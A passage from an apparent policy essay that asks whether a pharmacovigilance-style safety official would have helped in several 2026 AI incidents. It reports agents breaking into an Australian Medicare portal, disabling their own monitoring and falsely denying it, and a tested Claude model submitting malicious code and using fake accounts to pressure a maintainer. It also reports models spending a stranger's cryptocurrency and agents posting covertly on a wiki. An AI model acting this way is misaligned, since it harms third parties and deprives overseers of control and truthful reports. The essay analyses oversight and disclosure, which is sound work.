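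The government made the breach public later that month (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 24 September 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. It had told Services Australia that it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach and another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. A safety official would have helped most with the second delay.

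OpenAI explained that delay by saying it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A drug company may not wait like this. It sends the first case report when it has the minimum information and follows up later. A five-day deadline from 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. Even the 15 days that a drug company gets for a serious case would have brought the report forward by two weeks.

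The report would also have to go to the right recipient. Under the EU code it would go to Brussels, and under California's rules it would go to Sacramento. Neither set of rules clearly covers a case in which an internal model breaks into an Australian website and nobody is injured, and Australia does not plan to introduce its own AI safety law until 2027. A regulator that received the report would need a duty to pass it on, or the developer would need a duty to tell the victim directly.

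A safety official might at least have chosen a better address. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, adds that Australia's acting prime minister met Sam Altman in early September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it. An official whose job included contacting governments could have briefed Altman before the meeting or called Australia's cybersecurity agency. But some of the delay was on the Australian side, so governments also need a contact who answers at any hour.

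The eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach are harder to judge. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident prompted the company to look back. A coverage figure in the master file would have shown that nobody was watching many of these runs, and an inspector could have asked why agents with access to live websites had less supervision than those customers used. Reading a random sample of runs would have been almost useless, since the sample would be very unlikely to include one bad run among billions.

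The arrangement would likely have helped Australia find out sooner. It might have helped OpenAI notice sooner, but it would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on the coverage gap before June.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI's October cases caused less damage but bear more directly on the master file, because the agents interfered with the monitoring system that the file is supposed to describe. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent doing a repair on 3 October turned off automatic alerts to the security team. In a case OpenAI discovered on 6 October, another agent removed the monitor from a program it was moving, then told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

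OpenAI published an account on 20 October. The behaviour could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly, but the company said it had no satisfying explanation yet. It did not count the cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off.

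The second case is close to the deception that California's law describes, since the agent misled a person at its developer about a monitor, outside any test designed to provoke this. OpenAI would have to report the deception only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it did, the report was due by 21 October, a day after OpenAI's public account came out. The EU code's deadlines probably would not apply, because there was no serious harm.

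In the medicines system, these cases would count as deviations, like the broken call-centre feed at Marta's company. An AI official could require staff to grade and record them in the same way, and the interruption log proposed in the previous section would include any that lasted more than an hour.

An inspector could also have found the weakness by simply comparing counts. If 400 agent programs are running and the monitor is receiving data from only 392, someone needs to find the other eight. Marta's analyst found the 40 missing calls this way, and a computer could make this comparison every few minutes.

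The false denial makes the inspector's job harder. A call centre's software may lose a report, but it does not then tell a manager that the report was sent. Inspectors at an AI developer could not rely on an agent's account of its own work, and METR's finding about falsified transcripts suggests that they should be careful with some logs too. They would need to compare records that the agents could not change, as drug inspectors compare a company's database with EudraVigilance.

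The official might have helped in this case, mainly through a systematic and perhaps earlier search for the other programs that were running unmonitored. The official could not have stopped an agent from misreading an instruction, and OpenAI discovered and published both cases within weeks without such an official.

### The British test of Claude

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted.

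Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or a statutory safety official at the company, would have had little opportunity to intervene because the institute ran the test and controlled the model's access to the internet. Anthropic's master file would have described how the company monitors its own systems and its customers, so an inspector who visited Anthropic would have learned almost nothing about the institute's precautions.

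An official could have helped a little by attaching conditions when Anthropic supplied a model without its usual safeguards. The contract could have required the evaluator to isolate the model from real targets, monitor it throughout, and tell Anthropic within a day if it reached anyone outside. European drug companies need similar terms with their contractors. But an evaluator that needs a developer's permission is in a weak position if the developer also dictates how it tests, so these conditions should cover containment and leave the choice of tests to the evaluator.

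The arrangement would have made no real difference to the attack itself. The better remedy is to apply similar duties to public bodies that test dangerous models. European medicines law already requires regulators to run their own quality systems, and an AI institute could likewise keep a file on its testing systems and let another agency inspect it.

Anthropic's official would still have had to treat the results as a signal and check whether the released versions behaved the same way, because a model that attacks a stranger's project in a test might also do so when working for a customer.

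### Duties that begin too late

In none of the four cases was a customer using a released model in the ordinary way.

| Incident | What the model was doing | Covered if duties begin at release? | Covered if duties include internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Taking a test of its hacking ability | Doubtful, because an unreleased model did most of it | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Research during internal training and evaluation | Probably not | Yes |
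| Weakened monitoring | Coding for OpenAI's own staff | Doubtful, because nobody outside was using it | Yes |
| British test | Taking a public body's test | Probably not | Not without a rule on models lent to testers |

The most serious problem with copying the medicines rules is that an AI agent can affect strangers while its developer is still training it, whereas most people are first exposed to a medicine when it goes on sale.

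Medicines law also covers the earlier period, through separate EU rules for clinical trials. The sponsor must report unexpected serious reactions that it suspects the medicine caused, within seven days if they are fatal or life-threatening. AI developers would need something similar for training and testing. It would make sense for the same official to cover both periods, since they often involve the same staff and computers.

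The July break-in also shows a weakness in the exemption suggested earlier for small experiments that cannot reach outside systems, because OpenAI believed its evaluation was isolated. The exemption should therefore also depend on the model's abilities, so that a developer could not exclude its most capable agents from monitoring by claiming they were isolated.

How a developer classifies misbehaviour also affects whether the public learns of it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, largely as a research question to discuss in publications. It handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because it had affected security. Misbehaviour that did not look like a conventional security breach had no clear route to the public.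 A drug company can't choose to treat a case of jaundice as a research question, because the four-part test determines whether the case is a valid report.

### What disclosure already does

OpenAI's statement concerned its agents' use of DSEwiki, a German programming wiki. The agents had communicated through it for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story on 4 September after finding roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases.

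On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour, along with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 19 incidents by 16 October. The earliest happened in January and most happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet.

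OpenAI published 19 recent failures without a statutory official, which shows that such failures can come to light without one. This is a substantial achievement for a voluntary scheme. European drug regulators keep inspection reports largely confidential, so the public can probably learn more about OpenAI's recent failures than about those of most drug companies. Rival developers can also check their own systems for the same faults.

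But OpenAI published the framework after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode. Two members of Congress had already written to ask whether OpenAI knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face incident, and one of them, Pat Ryan, complained that it had refused to answer, according to Fortune. OpenAI also decides which incidents qualify and how severe they are, and it did not name the government website with the hospital data. A regulator with its own right to see the records could check whether 19 was the full count.

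A developer also can't disclose what it has missed. In the hospital-data case, the automated grader that scored the model's work did not consistently flag the misconduct. OpenAI says it has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. If the monitoring works, the list should get longer for a while, but that would not prove that the models are getting worse.

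### What liability already does

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The state can make this claim without a named official or a master file. If the case goes ahead, lawyers may be able to obtain internal documents that METR's terms did not cover, including any about the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

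The threat of lawsuits existed before July and did not prevent the break-in. It may have a stronger effect now that a state has sued, since a large award would give every developer a financial reason to watch its internal agents. There is no evidence either way yet, barely three weeks after the filing. Litigation is also slow. The Commission took more than five years to close its case against Roche, and a developer might replace its models many times in that time.

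A lawsuit might also discourage candour. OpenAI has admitted that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. That admission is useful to other developers, but California could quote it in court. The next company to have such an incident may let its lawyers write a much shorter report. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a company could not avoid the risk by staying silent. Legislators could also limit how far a prompt report counts against the company that files it.

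Liability and a safety official could support each other. A court could more easily decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care if the company had kept a dated record of its monitoring gaps and of any advice its managers had rejected. Managers would also have a reason to listen to the official, because that record could appear in court.

### Judging with hindsight

These verdicts are easier to reach in December than they would have been in June. The Hugging Face timeline contains only the warnings that turned out to matter, whereas an official at the time would have seen them among many others. Suppose a monitor reads two billion runs and wrongly flags one in 100,000. That produces 20,000 false alarms. Elena's ten reviewers can read 800 a day between them, so they would need 25 days.

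The cases are also a skewed sample. Three of the four come from OpenAI, which has published a long list of its failures, so they are weak evidence about whether its agents behave worse than those of companies that disclose less. All four became public because something had gone wrong. If a researcher noticed an odd message and stopped a run before it did any damage, the public may never have heard about it, and a safety official might have made no difference.

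An official cautious enough to stop the July evaluation might also have stopped a dozen harmless ones, perhaps including tests that would have made a later model safer. No one has published the figures needed to compare the harm from such mistakes with the benefits of having the official.

The decision on 27 June is the hardest fact to reconcile with the case for the arrangement. The alert reached the right department, and the responders knew about the message board and had connected it to the evaluation, but they still advised that the run could continue. A safety official with the same information and colleagues, and no experience of agents attacking another company, might well have agreed with them.
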